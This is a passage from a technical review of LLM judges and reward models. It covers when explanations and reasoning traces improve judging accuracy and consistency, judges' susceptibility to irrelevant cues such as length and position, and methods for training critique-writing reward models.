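Explaining did help when the prompt contained no criteria, as the lower half of the table shows. The explained scores then correlated better with human scores, whether or not the researchers averaged them. The gap was largest when the prompt also lacked a reference answer, where single scores correlated at 0.466 with an explanation and 0.378 without one. Writing feedback requires a judge to set a standard for a good answer, which is presumably more useful when the prompt doesn't already contain one.

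Explaining also made GPT-4o more consistent when it had a reference answer but no criteria. Yamauchi and colleagues measured agreement among the five sampled scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scoring. Without criteria, alpha was 0.909 for explained scores and 0.818 for direct ones. With the full prompt, it was about 0.91 for both. A narrower spread is therefore not always a loss, because when a judge lacks a clear standard, some of the spread in its direct scores is noise that a critique can reduce.

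If explanations help by supplying a standard, a judge might do better to write that standard once per question and reuse it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found evidence for this. They suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, even for the same question. When they had a judge write a rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, the rate at which swapping the answers led to contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1%. A judge that writes a fresh critique for each pair can still favor brevity in one comparison and detail in another.

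### Newer judges

All four judges in the main study date from 2024, and three of them are small. Feng and colleagues tested 13 models as judges, including GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro, with and without explanations. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had the judges compare every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all the answers came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is closer to reinforcement learning, where a judge compares answers from a single policy. For five of the judges, the table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge contradicted itself when the order of the answers was swapped, first with an explanation and then without one.

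| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2 → 8.2 | 25.0 → 24.4 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 → 15.2 | 43.6 → 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 → 12.9 | 46.7 → 34.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 → 18.0 | 41.3 → 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 → 36.4 | 57.3 → 62.5 |

On the easy set, removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent. On the hard set, it made seven less consistent and six more consistent, though three of those six barely improved. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need explanations on hard pairs, while some of the best do as well or better without them. But the effect doesn't consistently track ability. GPT-4o-mini was one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, yet its inconsistency fell from 50.2% to 41.7% without explanations, while GPT-5-Chat's hardly changed.

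The contrast between the two sets is clearest in mathematics. Without explanations, 12 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy mathematics pairs, but nine became more consistent on hard ones. Working through a solution should help a judge separate a correct answer from a plainly wrong one. But when two answers from the same strong model are both right, writing a critique may lead the judge to invent a difference. The study doesn't directly test whether this causes the contrast.

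Consistency is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. A judge that declares a tie in both orders counts as consistent, so direct verdicts could score well by including more ties. Judges that contradicted themselves less also made fewer errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but this was calculated across different models and may not hold for one model under two prompts.

Some of these judges, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, reason before their visible reply even when the prompt forbids an explanation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that long reasoning traces helped small Qwen 3 judges. Such traces leave far more room for checking an answer than a short explanation does.

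Reasoning of this kind is now common among judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on deciding whether 600 answers to difficult questions matched a reference answer. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and lowering their reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. But both settings allowed some reasoning, and a reference answer makes the task much easier than judging an open-ended reply. If a reasoning model settles on a verdict while it reasons, sharpening may happen before it writes a visible explanation, and removing that explanation would not restore the lost spread.

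## Switching a reasoning model's thinking on and off

Some reasoning models let users turn thinking off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without a reasoning trace. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model compared pairs of answers from RewardBench in both orders, and the prompt was the same in both modes. The table gives percent accuracy without thinking, then with it.

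| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

In the Reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code, thinking raised accuracy by about 20 points at every model size. On Chat Hard, which includes well-written answers to a slightly different question from the one asked, only the two larger models gained much. On Safety, thinking made almost no difference to the two smaller models. The 4B model gained an average of 10.5 points on the whole test and 8.9 points on a version covering 23 languages.

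Thinking also made some verdicts worse. On Chat Hard, the 4B model judged 22.5% of items correctly only with thinking enabled and 4.0% correctly only with it disabled. On Safety, the figures were 6.2% and 2.7%.

### What the extra tokens buy

Jayarao and colleagues estimate that thinking multiplied the 4B model's total computation by about 1.5 in Chat and 2.5 in Reasoning. These totals include reading the prompt, which takes the same computation with or without thinking. For writing output alone, the multiples are about 4 and 7. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that thinking used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens as not thinking, depending on the dataset.

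The same estimates suggest that the non-thinking judge also wrote explanations. In Chat, the 4B model used about 18% as much computation to write its output as to read the prompt, far more than it would need to write just "A" or "B". The study therefore seems to compare a long trace with a short explanation rather than with no explanation.

Other ways of using more computation helped less than thinking. Taking the majority of three non-thinking verdicts used more computation than thinking in every section, but raised the 4B model's accuracy only from 60.1% to 61.7% on Chat Hard and from 77.1% to 77.8% on Reasoning. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt multiplied computation by about eight and gave less than half the gain from thinking.

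Since the benefit varies so much, a developer could turn thinking on only for some items. With a limited budget, it is worth using when

p₁ − p₀ > λ (c₁ − c₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a correct verdict with and without thinking, c₁ and c₀ are the costs, and λ is the value of a unit of computation in terms of accuracy. By Jayarao and colleagues' figures, a unit of extra computation bought about six times as many additional correct verdicts in Reasoning as in Chat. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to make this choice from the text of the question and answers. On data like its training data, it matched and often beat the accuracy of always thinking at about half the cost. It could only beat it by recognizing some of the items on which thinking does harm.

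### Written criteria in place of thinking

On Safety, a written rubric helped the two larger models more than thinking did. The 4B model scored 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. For the 1.7B model, the figures were 84.5% and 71.7%. The 0.6B model did slightly worse with the rubric than with neither, so a judge apparently needs some ability to apply a rubric before it helps.

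Jayarao and colleagues explain that judging safety means applying a policy, which a model can't work out by reasoning alone. But their rubrics also supplied part of the answer. Each group of questions had its own rubric, and the safety rubrics stated whether the right response was to refuse. One required a clear refusal of dangerous requests, and another penalized unnecessary refusals of harmless questions that only sound dangerous. A judge scoring answers during training would usually have to decide which kind of request it had. The study also didn't combine the rubrics with thinking, so it doesn't show whether thinking adds anything once the policy is clear.

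Experiments on clinical notes also suggest that good instructions can replace some thinking. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge using a prompt found by automatic search scored 0.546 on 151 pairs without reasoning and 0.669 with high reasoning effort. With a carefully engineered prompt, it scored 0.635 without reasoning, and reasoning added only 0.013, which could be chance. Yamauchi and colleagues had similarly found that short explanations helped GPT-4o mainly when its prompt contained no criteria.

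### Irrelevant cues

To measure bias, Jayarao and colleagues changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict and recorded how often the 4B model's verdict stayed the same. They used 1,000 RewardBench items for most of these tests.

| Change | Consistency without thinking (%) | Consistency with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
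| Attributing an answer to, say, "ChatGPT" or a "Human Expert" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Giving an answer's author a demographic label | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Adding an unrelated sentence about volunteer work | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Padding the worse answer with redundant text | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Average consistency rose in every test. But in the test that added a label such as "ChatGPT" to an answer, consistency fell from 97.7% to 96.9% in Chat and from 85.7% to 83.7% in Chat Hard. Those drops are small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in this test's average came entirely from the Reasoning section.

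Thinking may have made verdicts more consistent mainly by making them less random, rather than by reducing a cue's influence. Both modes generated text partly at random, so some verdicts would have changed even without a cue. Suppose a judge sees no cue and picks answer A with probability 0.6. Two independent runs then agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. If thinking raises the probability to 0.95, they agree in about 90% of cases.

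In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this problem by measuring the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong after they added a misleading cue. They tested 11 generative judges and seven scalar reward models on up to 12 biases, and concluded that strong reasoning makes generative judges less biased. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini changed 11.8% and 12.3% of their correct verdicts, compared with 35.2% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

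These are different models, though, not one model in two modes. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace, changed 12.4%. Averaged over the nine biases that also apply to scalar models, the rates are about 9% for Kimi, 12% for DeepSeek-R1, 14% for o4-mini and 11.4% for a scalar model with 8 billion parameters. A judge can evidently become fairly resistant to such cues without reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues credit the scalar model's result to large, carefully filtered training data.

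Length, position and attractive formatting remained a problem across the judges as a whole. Length misled o4-mini in 30.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 22.5%, and formatting misled them in 13.7% and 17.6%. Position had less effect on these two models, at 9.1% and 7.9%. Length and formatting are the greater worry for a developer who trains a policy on the scores, because the policy can learn to write longer and better-formatted answers but can't control where its answer appears.

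### Cases where reasoning models were more biased

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version of it with the ordinary models they came from, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B respectively. In one test, they supported a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with a false appeal to authority. The small version of R1 lost 32 percentage points of accuracy in history and 26 in psychology, while Llama lost 17 and 6. The full R1 lost much less than V3 in mathematics and chemistry and about as much in history and psychology.

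They also report that reasoning models favor the second of two answers, but V3, which is not a reasoning model, favored it more strongly than R1 did. On one set of human preferences, V3 was right 93% of the time when the better answer came second and 39% when it came first, compared with 85% and 60% for R1. On the same set, Llama favored the first answer, while the small version of R1 leaned toward the second. In both pairs, the reasoning model's preference was weaker. The models in each pair also differ in their further training, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether the trace or the training caused the differences.

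In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 legal cases that had no clear right answer because real appeal judges had disagreed on them. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge configurations chose a winner. The configurations formed ten pairs that differed mainly in reasoning. One pair compared Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, while the pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared higher and lower reasoning settings.

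A judge's persuadability for two advocates is

|w₁ − w₂| / 2n,

where w₁ and w₂ are their wins in n trials. Since each advocate argued either side at random, a judge that ignored the arguments should score close to 0. If one advocate wins 70 trials out of 100, the score is 0.20. More reasoning lowered average persuadability for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 0.128 to 0.103) but raised it for Qwen3-32B (from 0.152 to 0.195), and few such differences were statistically significant.

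It is unclear whether a higher or lower score is better. A good judge should respond to stronger arguments, and a judge can score low because it can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores, but it reversed its decision in 57.8% of trials when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties, compared with 31.0% with medium reasoning.

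Order is a clearer test because it should never change a verdict. More reasoning increased the share of reversed decisions in seven of the ten pairs, reduced it in two and left it unchanged in one. The share rose from 19.8% to 25.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 16.4% to 24.1% for DeepSeek. Each figure comes from little more than 100 trials, and many of the differences amount to a few verdicts. Still, the small Qwen3 judge's large gain in consistency on RewardBench did not appear in these cases.

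### More thinking in newer models

Newer models often let developers adjust reasoning effort, and the effect depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades on 84% of 200 proofs at its default setting. Increasing its reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens changed ten decisions but left agreement at 84%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. Gemini was already doing substantial reasoning by default, so its result doesn't show that it could grade proofs equally well without reasoning.

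More effort doesn't reliably remove position bias either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had judges score single answers by choosing from a list of score descriptions. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge should therefore choose each position equally often. On a set of stories, their measure of bias for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort, all above the 9.5 threshold for statistical significance. Agreement with human ratings didn't reliably improve with effort.

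*Tampered ML* (2026) shows that a judge can notice an error and still be swayed by the order of the options. Claude models compared a machine-learning research proposal with a copy containing a planted flaw, and they often picked the original in one order but not in the other. In the order where Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, its stated reasons identified the flaw 92% of the time, so most of its correct choices were not lucky guesses. Several models also wrote longer reasoning traces and reported less confidence when the original came second.

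Raising a model's thinking limit does not always make it think much more. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) measured how many tokens models used for thinking while making business decisions that contained biasing cues. When the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose only from 437 to 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit. More thinking did not reliably reduce bias in any model. These were not grading tasks, but the legal study compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same two limits, and the model may have thought a similar amount under both.

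### Why thinking helps more than short explanations

The gains on RewardBench contrast with what Wang, Zhang and Choi found, which was that short prompted explanations often made judges less accurate. The difference may come from training. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, which may teach the models to test their steps and correct mistakes in a way that an ordinary model asked for a brief explanation does not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues take their results as evidence that this skill transfers to judging. But thinking mode also produces far more text, and none of these experiments separates the effect of training from that of length. A direct test would compare reasoning traces and prompted explanations of equal length.

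The form of the verdict could also matter. Both Qwen3 studies, by Jayarao and colleagues and by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, asked for the better of two answers. Short explanations did the clearest harm when judges scored one answer at a time and the researchers used the mean score. Neither study tested thinking under those conditions, so we don't know whether a long trace would cause the same loss through sharpening.

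The best-supported explanation is that thinking helps a judge find errors it can check. Across three benchmarks, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found the largest and most cost-effective gains in mathematics and coding, while judgments about safety and knowledge improved little or got worse. Thinking apparently doesn't help just because a question has a correct answer. A judge can recalculate a sum from what is on the page, but if it doesn't know a historical date, more thinking won't supply it. In some of the failures they examined, reasoning led the judge to consider irrelevant factors.

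This is only a partial test, because the categories differ in other ways. The 4B model was already right on 95% of Chat items without thinking, which left little room for improvement. Mathematics also resembles the problems that developers train reasoning models on. A stronger test would keep the questions the same and vary only whether the worse answer contains an error that the judge can verify.

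## Training reward models to write critiques

Prompting only draws on what a judge can already do, so developers also train reward models to write critiques before they score. This is harder than training a scalar model because preference data contains no critiques to learn from. Early designs, from 2024, trained the reward model to imitate critiques from other language models. Most designs since 2025 have the reward model generate its own critiques and reinforce those that lead to correct verdicts.

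### A critique followed by a scalar score

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) gave one model two output layers, one for text and one for a number. The model writes a critique c of answer y to prompt x, then uses all three to compute a score r(x, y, c).

To train it, they had a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, write critiques of every chosen and rejected answer, and taught the reward model to imitate them. The reward model then wrote its own critiques of the same answers, which replaced the larger model's. In the last step, it learned to score and to write at the same time, by minimizing

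L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) − λ [log p(c⁺ | x, y⁺) + log p(c⁻ | x, y⁻)].

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and c⁺ and c⁻ are their critiques. The first term is the Bradley-Terry penalty, except that each score also depends on a critique. The second term, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting text badly. It keeps the model able to write critiques while it learns to score.

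On RewardBench, the critique-writing models were more accurate than scalar models trained on the same pairs, by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. They gained in all four sections. But the scalar models were not trained on the 405B model's critiques. The 405B model had also chosen which answers were better, so its critiques explained the labels that the reward models had to learn. The gain therefore combines the effect of explaining with the effect of more informative training data.

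When Ankner and colleagues trained the score on the 405B model's critiques instead of replacing them, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller reward model and 3.03 for the larger one. By subtraction, the smaller model would have scored about a point below a scalar model with no critiques.

Training a reward model on better critiques than its own can make its scores worse. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a strong critic objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. An answer that draws no objection is then right about 90% of the time. If the reward model's own critiques object to only 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, that figure falls to 60%. A reward model that learns to score answers from the strong critic's text will therefore give too much weight to the lack of an objection in its own critiques.

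The quality of the critiques matters even without this mismatch. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from other models to the input of a scalar reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section was 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, and 43.1% with critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat. With a 35-billion-parameter base model, the LLaMA2-7B-Chat critiques did not lower accuracy on that section (71.8% without them and 73.9% with them). More capable reward models may be better at ignoring bad critiques.

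### "Yes" or "No" after checking the solution

The verifiers by Zhang and colleagues, which score a solution by the probability of the word "Yes", have no separate scoring layer. They learn critique and verdict together as text, with the loss

L = L_verify + λ L_solve.

Both terms penalize the model for predicting text badly. L_verify applies to critiques that end in the right "Yes" or "No", and L_solve applies to correct solutions to the problems. Learning to solve problems made the verifiers better at checking solutions, although too much of this training could make them worse.

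Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the training critiques for school mathematics. Keeping only the critiques that reach the right verdict still lets through many bad ones, because a guess is right half the time. If 20% of the critiques contain sound reasoning and the rest guess, this filter keeps all of the sound critiques and half of the guesses, so only a third of the remaining critiques are sound. Zhang and colleagues therefore also showed Gemini a correct reference solution while it wrote, which considerably improved the verifiers.

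They also trained a version that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately. It did about as well as a scalar classifier or slightly better, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning, not from putting the verdict into words. The verifiers, trained only on grade-school problems, were then used to pick the best of 32 solutions to harder problems. On college mathematics, the scalar classifier's picks were right 53.0% of the time and the critique-writing verifier's 56.1%, compared with 47.6% for a single unselected solution. On elementary mathematics, the two verifiers were only half a percentage point apart. Here too, only the critique-writing verifier had learned from critiques by a more capable model.

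### Learning from correct verdicts

A reward model that learns by imitating critiques can inherit the teacher's mistakes, and it gets no feedback on which critiques lead it to the right verdict. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback. The reward model writes several judgments of the same pair of responses, and training makes the judgments with correct verdicts more likely.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If the model judges a pair eight times and gets it right six times, the average reward is 0.5. In the simplest version of the method, each correct judgment then counts as 0.5 above average and each wrong one as 1.5 below. The update applies to the whole judgment, including the critique, so a critique with bad reasons gets full credit if the verdict happens to be right. For this reason, Li and colleagues, as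 well as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also use human critiques in training.

RM-R1 still starts by imitating about 8,700 critiques from stronger models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were told which answer was preferred and asked to justify it. It is then prompted to sort questions into two types. For mathematics, code and similar tasks, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench for a 32-billion-parameter model.

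| Stage | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement only | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| Reinforcement with sorting and criteria | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Imitation first, then all of the above | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |

Reinforcement made the model worse on Chat, by about 12 of the section's 358 items, and imitating critiques first largely prevented this.

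Chen and colleagues illustrate what imitation adds with an example about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A model trained by reinforcement alone preferred a long, tidy list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer, partly because the list included vision loss, which it labeled untypical. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so this objection is weak at best, but a reward for the verdict alone would not have penalized it.

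Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, made lucky verdicts rarer by showing the judge each pair in both orders and giving one of its rewards only when both verdicts are correct. Guessing earns this reward only 25% of the time, as on JudgeBench, and always picking the first answer never earns it. The researchers also trained a pointwise judge using only pairs. It scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earns a reward if the better answer gets the higher score.

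J1 was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, without human preferences. For 17,000 prompts from real users, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, which presumably made a worse answer to the original. Another 5,000 pairs matched a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs with a method that doesn't continuously generate new judgments during training. On JudgeBench, J1 scored 42.0% to EvalPlanner's 30.2% with 8 billion parameters, and 60.0% to 56.6% with 70 billion. This shows the value of J1's training method, but since both judges explain themselves, it doesn't show whether explaining helps.

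DeepSeek's model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) scores answers pointwise, after writing principles for the question and critiquing the answer against them. It can repeat this several times and vote, with help from a second model trained to improve on plain voting. Whitehouse and colleagues list it at 62.2% on PPE, a large benchmark of human preferences and checkable answers, and at 65.2% when it votes over 32 samples.

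### Comparisons with the same base model and data

To isolate the effect of explaining, researchers need to train two reward models from the same base model on the same pairs and let only one write critiques. Chen and colleagues come close with their 32-billion-parameter model. RMB, in the last column, is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
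| Verdict only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Imitate critiques, then verdict only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Critique, then verdict (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The model in the middle row helps separate the effect of writing critiques from the effect of learning from a more informative teacher. It also learned from the stronger models' critiques but gave its verdicts without writing any, and it did little better than the model that had never seen them. Most of the gain therefore seems to require writing the critique at the time of judging. However, RM-R1 learned its verdicts by reinforcement and the other two models by imitation, which could explain part of the difference.

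A smaller experiment used imitation to train both models on about 9,000 examples. Critiques raised accuracy from 66.9% to 72.0% on RMB, from 74.8% to 76.3% on RM-Bench, and from 88.8% to 89.0% on RewardBench. The model that writes critiques again has the advantage of learning from the teacher's, but the two comparisons have different weaknesses and show a similar pattern.

In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Qwen3-4B on the same 43,201 examples. They used reinforcement learning to train the generative model, without critiques from a stronger model. On held-out examples from the same sources, the scalar model ranked answers better, achieving a rank correlation of 0.673 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.588 for the generative model. If there were no ties, the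 scalar model would have put about 84% of pairs in the right order and the generative model about 79%.

On other benchmarks, the result varied by subject. The table gives percent accuracy on RM-Bench and on the part of PPE with checkable answers.

| Test | Scalar | Generative, before training | Generative, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: chat | 71.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 71.1 | 85.0 | 90.9 |
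| RM-Bench: code | 65.0 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 94.8 | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| PPE: mathematics | 76.1 | 89.0 | 85.6 |
| PPE: graduate-level science | 58.4 | 61.7 | 59.1 |
| PPE: short programs | 59.5 | 56.9 | 50.0 |
| PPE: following instructions | 64.1 | 53.2 | 52.3 |

Overall, the trained generative model scored higher on RM-Bench (81.3% versus 75.7%) and lower on PPE (64.0% versus 65.8%). It had a large advantage in mathematics, but most of that advantage existed before any training as a reward model. An ordinary language model can already solve many of these problems, and writing a critique lets it use that ability.

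The generative model was also more accurate when style was misleading. On RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate than the correct one, it scored 75.9% against the scalar model's 61.6%. On the easiest comparisons, the two models scored within a point. Lee and colleagues conclude that the scalar model had learned superficial cues that work on familiar data and fail elsewhere. Those cues could also explain why the scalar model did better on the held-out examples. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the scalar model received one answer at a time while the generative model received all the candidates together.

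The clearest failure is on short programs, where the generative model did no better than guessing after training. Whitehouse and colleagues report a similar result for DeepSeek's generative model, which scored 50.1% on the same kind of program, while a scalar model of the same size from the same work scored 68.8%. The scalar model also won on PPE as a whole, by 67.5% to 62.2%, even though the generative one had an extra 1.27 million examples of judging. A judge writing a critique has to trace the code without running it, which is easy to get wrong. The larger J1 model still reached 66.0% on these programs, so generative models don't always fail at them.

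In these comparisons, the advantage of critiques is more limited than their developers' headline results suggest. Critiques help a lot in mathematics and when style is misleading, but little or not at all on RewardBench's easier pairs. They can also make judgments worse when the judge can't carry out the check it describes.

### Published scores side by side

The advantage looks larger in benchmark tables. The scores below come from a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who copied many of them from other papers. The first four columns of scores are for sections of RM-Bench.

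| Model | Type | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 66.6 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 79.4 | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| RewardAnything-8B | Generative | 76.7 | 90.3 | 75.2 | 90.2 | 83.1 | 62.6 |
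| RM-R1-32B | Generative | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| GRAM-R² | Generative | 76.0 | 89.8 | 80.6 | 96.2 | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on verdicts | Generative | 68.7 | 95.9 | 81.3 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on verdicts and reasons | Generative | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The best generative model scores about 17 points higher than the best scalar one on each benchmark. Nearly all of its lead on RM-Bench comes from mathematics and code. In chat, the generative models range from slightly worse than the scalar ones to somewhat better, and in safety most are about equal to them.

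The generative models' lead can't be attributed to writing critiques, because the models differ in too many other ways. Both scalar models date from 2024 and use base models from that time. Most of the generative models are newer, and their base models had learned far more mathematics and code. Lee and colleagues trained a scalar model from Qwen3-4B that scored 75.7% on RM-Bench, about five points above both Skywork models, despite being much smaller. Their generative model, trained from the same base model on the same data, led their scalar model by 5.6 points.

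The amount of training data also differs. GRAM-R² was trained on more than a million examples, while RM-R1 took much of its data from the Skywork collection, which has about 80,000. A generative model also uses far more computation per judgment than a scalar one. A fair comparison would have to give the scalar model as much computation, for example by making it larger.

Even the scores for a single model vary between papers. Wang and colleagues list the larger Skywork model at 70.5% on RM-Bench, while Chen and colleagues list it at 67.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scores 88.6% in the J1 paper, and an updated version scores 72.8% in the comparison above. Different prompts, model versions or scoring rules could contribute, and these differences can evidently matter as much as the choice between a scalar and a generative model.

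### Reasoning only when quick samples disagree

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network to decide when a judge should reason. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, instead base that decision on how often the model agrees with itself. The model first gives five answers without reasoning. If at least four agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of thought, and a small scoring model picks the best. The scoring model is trained to match reference ratings of reasoning and to score better reasoning above worse reasoning by a margin.

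In one set of mathematics problems, 58% needed no written reasoning. The table shows the results when Xue and colleagues removed each part from a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Computation (trillion operations) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning on every problem | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Voting instead of the scoring model | 72.8 | 15.9 | 2.2 |
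| Neither part | 69.1 | 23.7 | 3.6 |

Selective reasoning cut computation and time by about a third each. Xue and colleagues claim savings of 49% and 62%, but their measurements don't support these figures. Computation fell from 23.4 to 15.7, a decrease of 33%, whereas 49% matches the increase from 15.7 to 23.4. They also report the same 78.4% accuracy for a model half the size and on a different set of problems, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

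Accuracy rose by 3.2 points when the model skipped reasoning on the problems where its quick answers agreed. This fits the earlier finding that thinking turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On RM-Bench, the method scored 70.1%, 76.4% and 79.2% at three sizes, nearly the same as RM-R1 with base models of those sizes (70.2%, 76.1% and 79.1%). Selective reasoning therefore seems to lose little accuracy, though the two methods used different training data.

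The savings were measured on solving problems, so they may not carry over to judging. Five guesses at the answer to a mathematics problem will rarely agree by chance. But a pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so if a judge picks at random, at least four of five verdicts will match 37.5% of the time. Agreement also can't reveal a consistent bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will give the same verdict every time, so it will never go on to the reasoning step.

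### Training the trace for the score that follows

Reinforcement from verdicts rewards a reasoning trace for leading to the right choice. But a policy trains on scores, and such a trace may not lead to the most accurate score. Lee and colleagues' LatentRM instead rewards traces for the quality of the score. One copy of the base model reads the prompt and the candidate answers, then writes a trace with criteria, an evaluation of each answer, and a written score for each. A second copy, with a scalar output, reads the prompt, answers, and trace and produces the final scores.

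If ℓ is the annotators' ranking of the candidate answers y, the ideal goal is to make ℓ as probable as possible under the mixture over critiques. This is hard to optimize directly, so LatentRM maximizes a quantity that can never exceed it:

log Σ_c p(c | x, y) · p(ℓ | x, y, c) ≥ Σ_c p(c | x, y) · log p(ℓ | x, y, c).

The right side is the log probability of the annotators' ranking, averaged over traces c. Training raises this average by adjusting the scalar copy to give that ranking a higher probability, and the writing copy to favor traces that make the ranking more probable than average.

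Suppose two traces are equally likely, and the scores that follow them give the correct ranking probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.11 and −0.51. Their average is −0.31, so training makes the first trace more likely and the second less likely. A reward based only on whether the verdict was correct would be the same for both. A trace that led to a probability of 0.05 would get −3.00, so this objective penalizes confident mistakes heavily. That should counteract the overconfidence that short explanations caused in GPT-4o.

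A more conventional way to handle such a sum is to train another model to write traces after being shown the correct ranking. Lee and colleagues rejected this partly because such a model might invent a justification for whatever ranking it was given. The same concern applies to the critiques that RM-R1 imitates.

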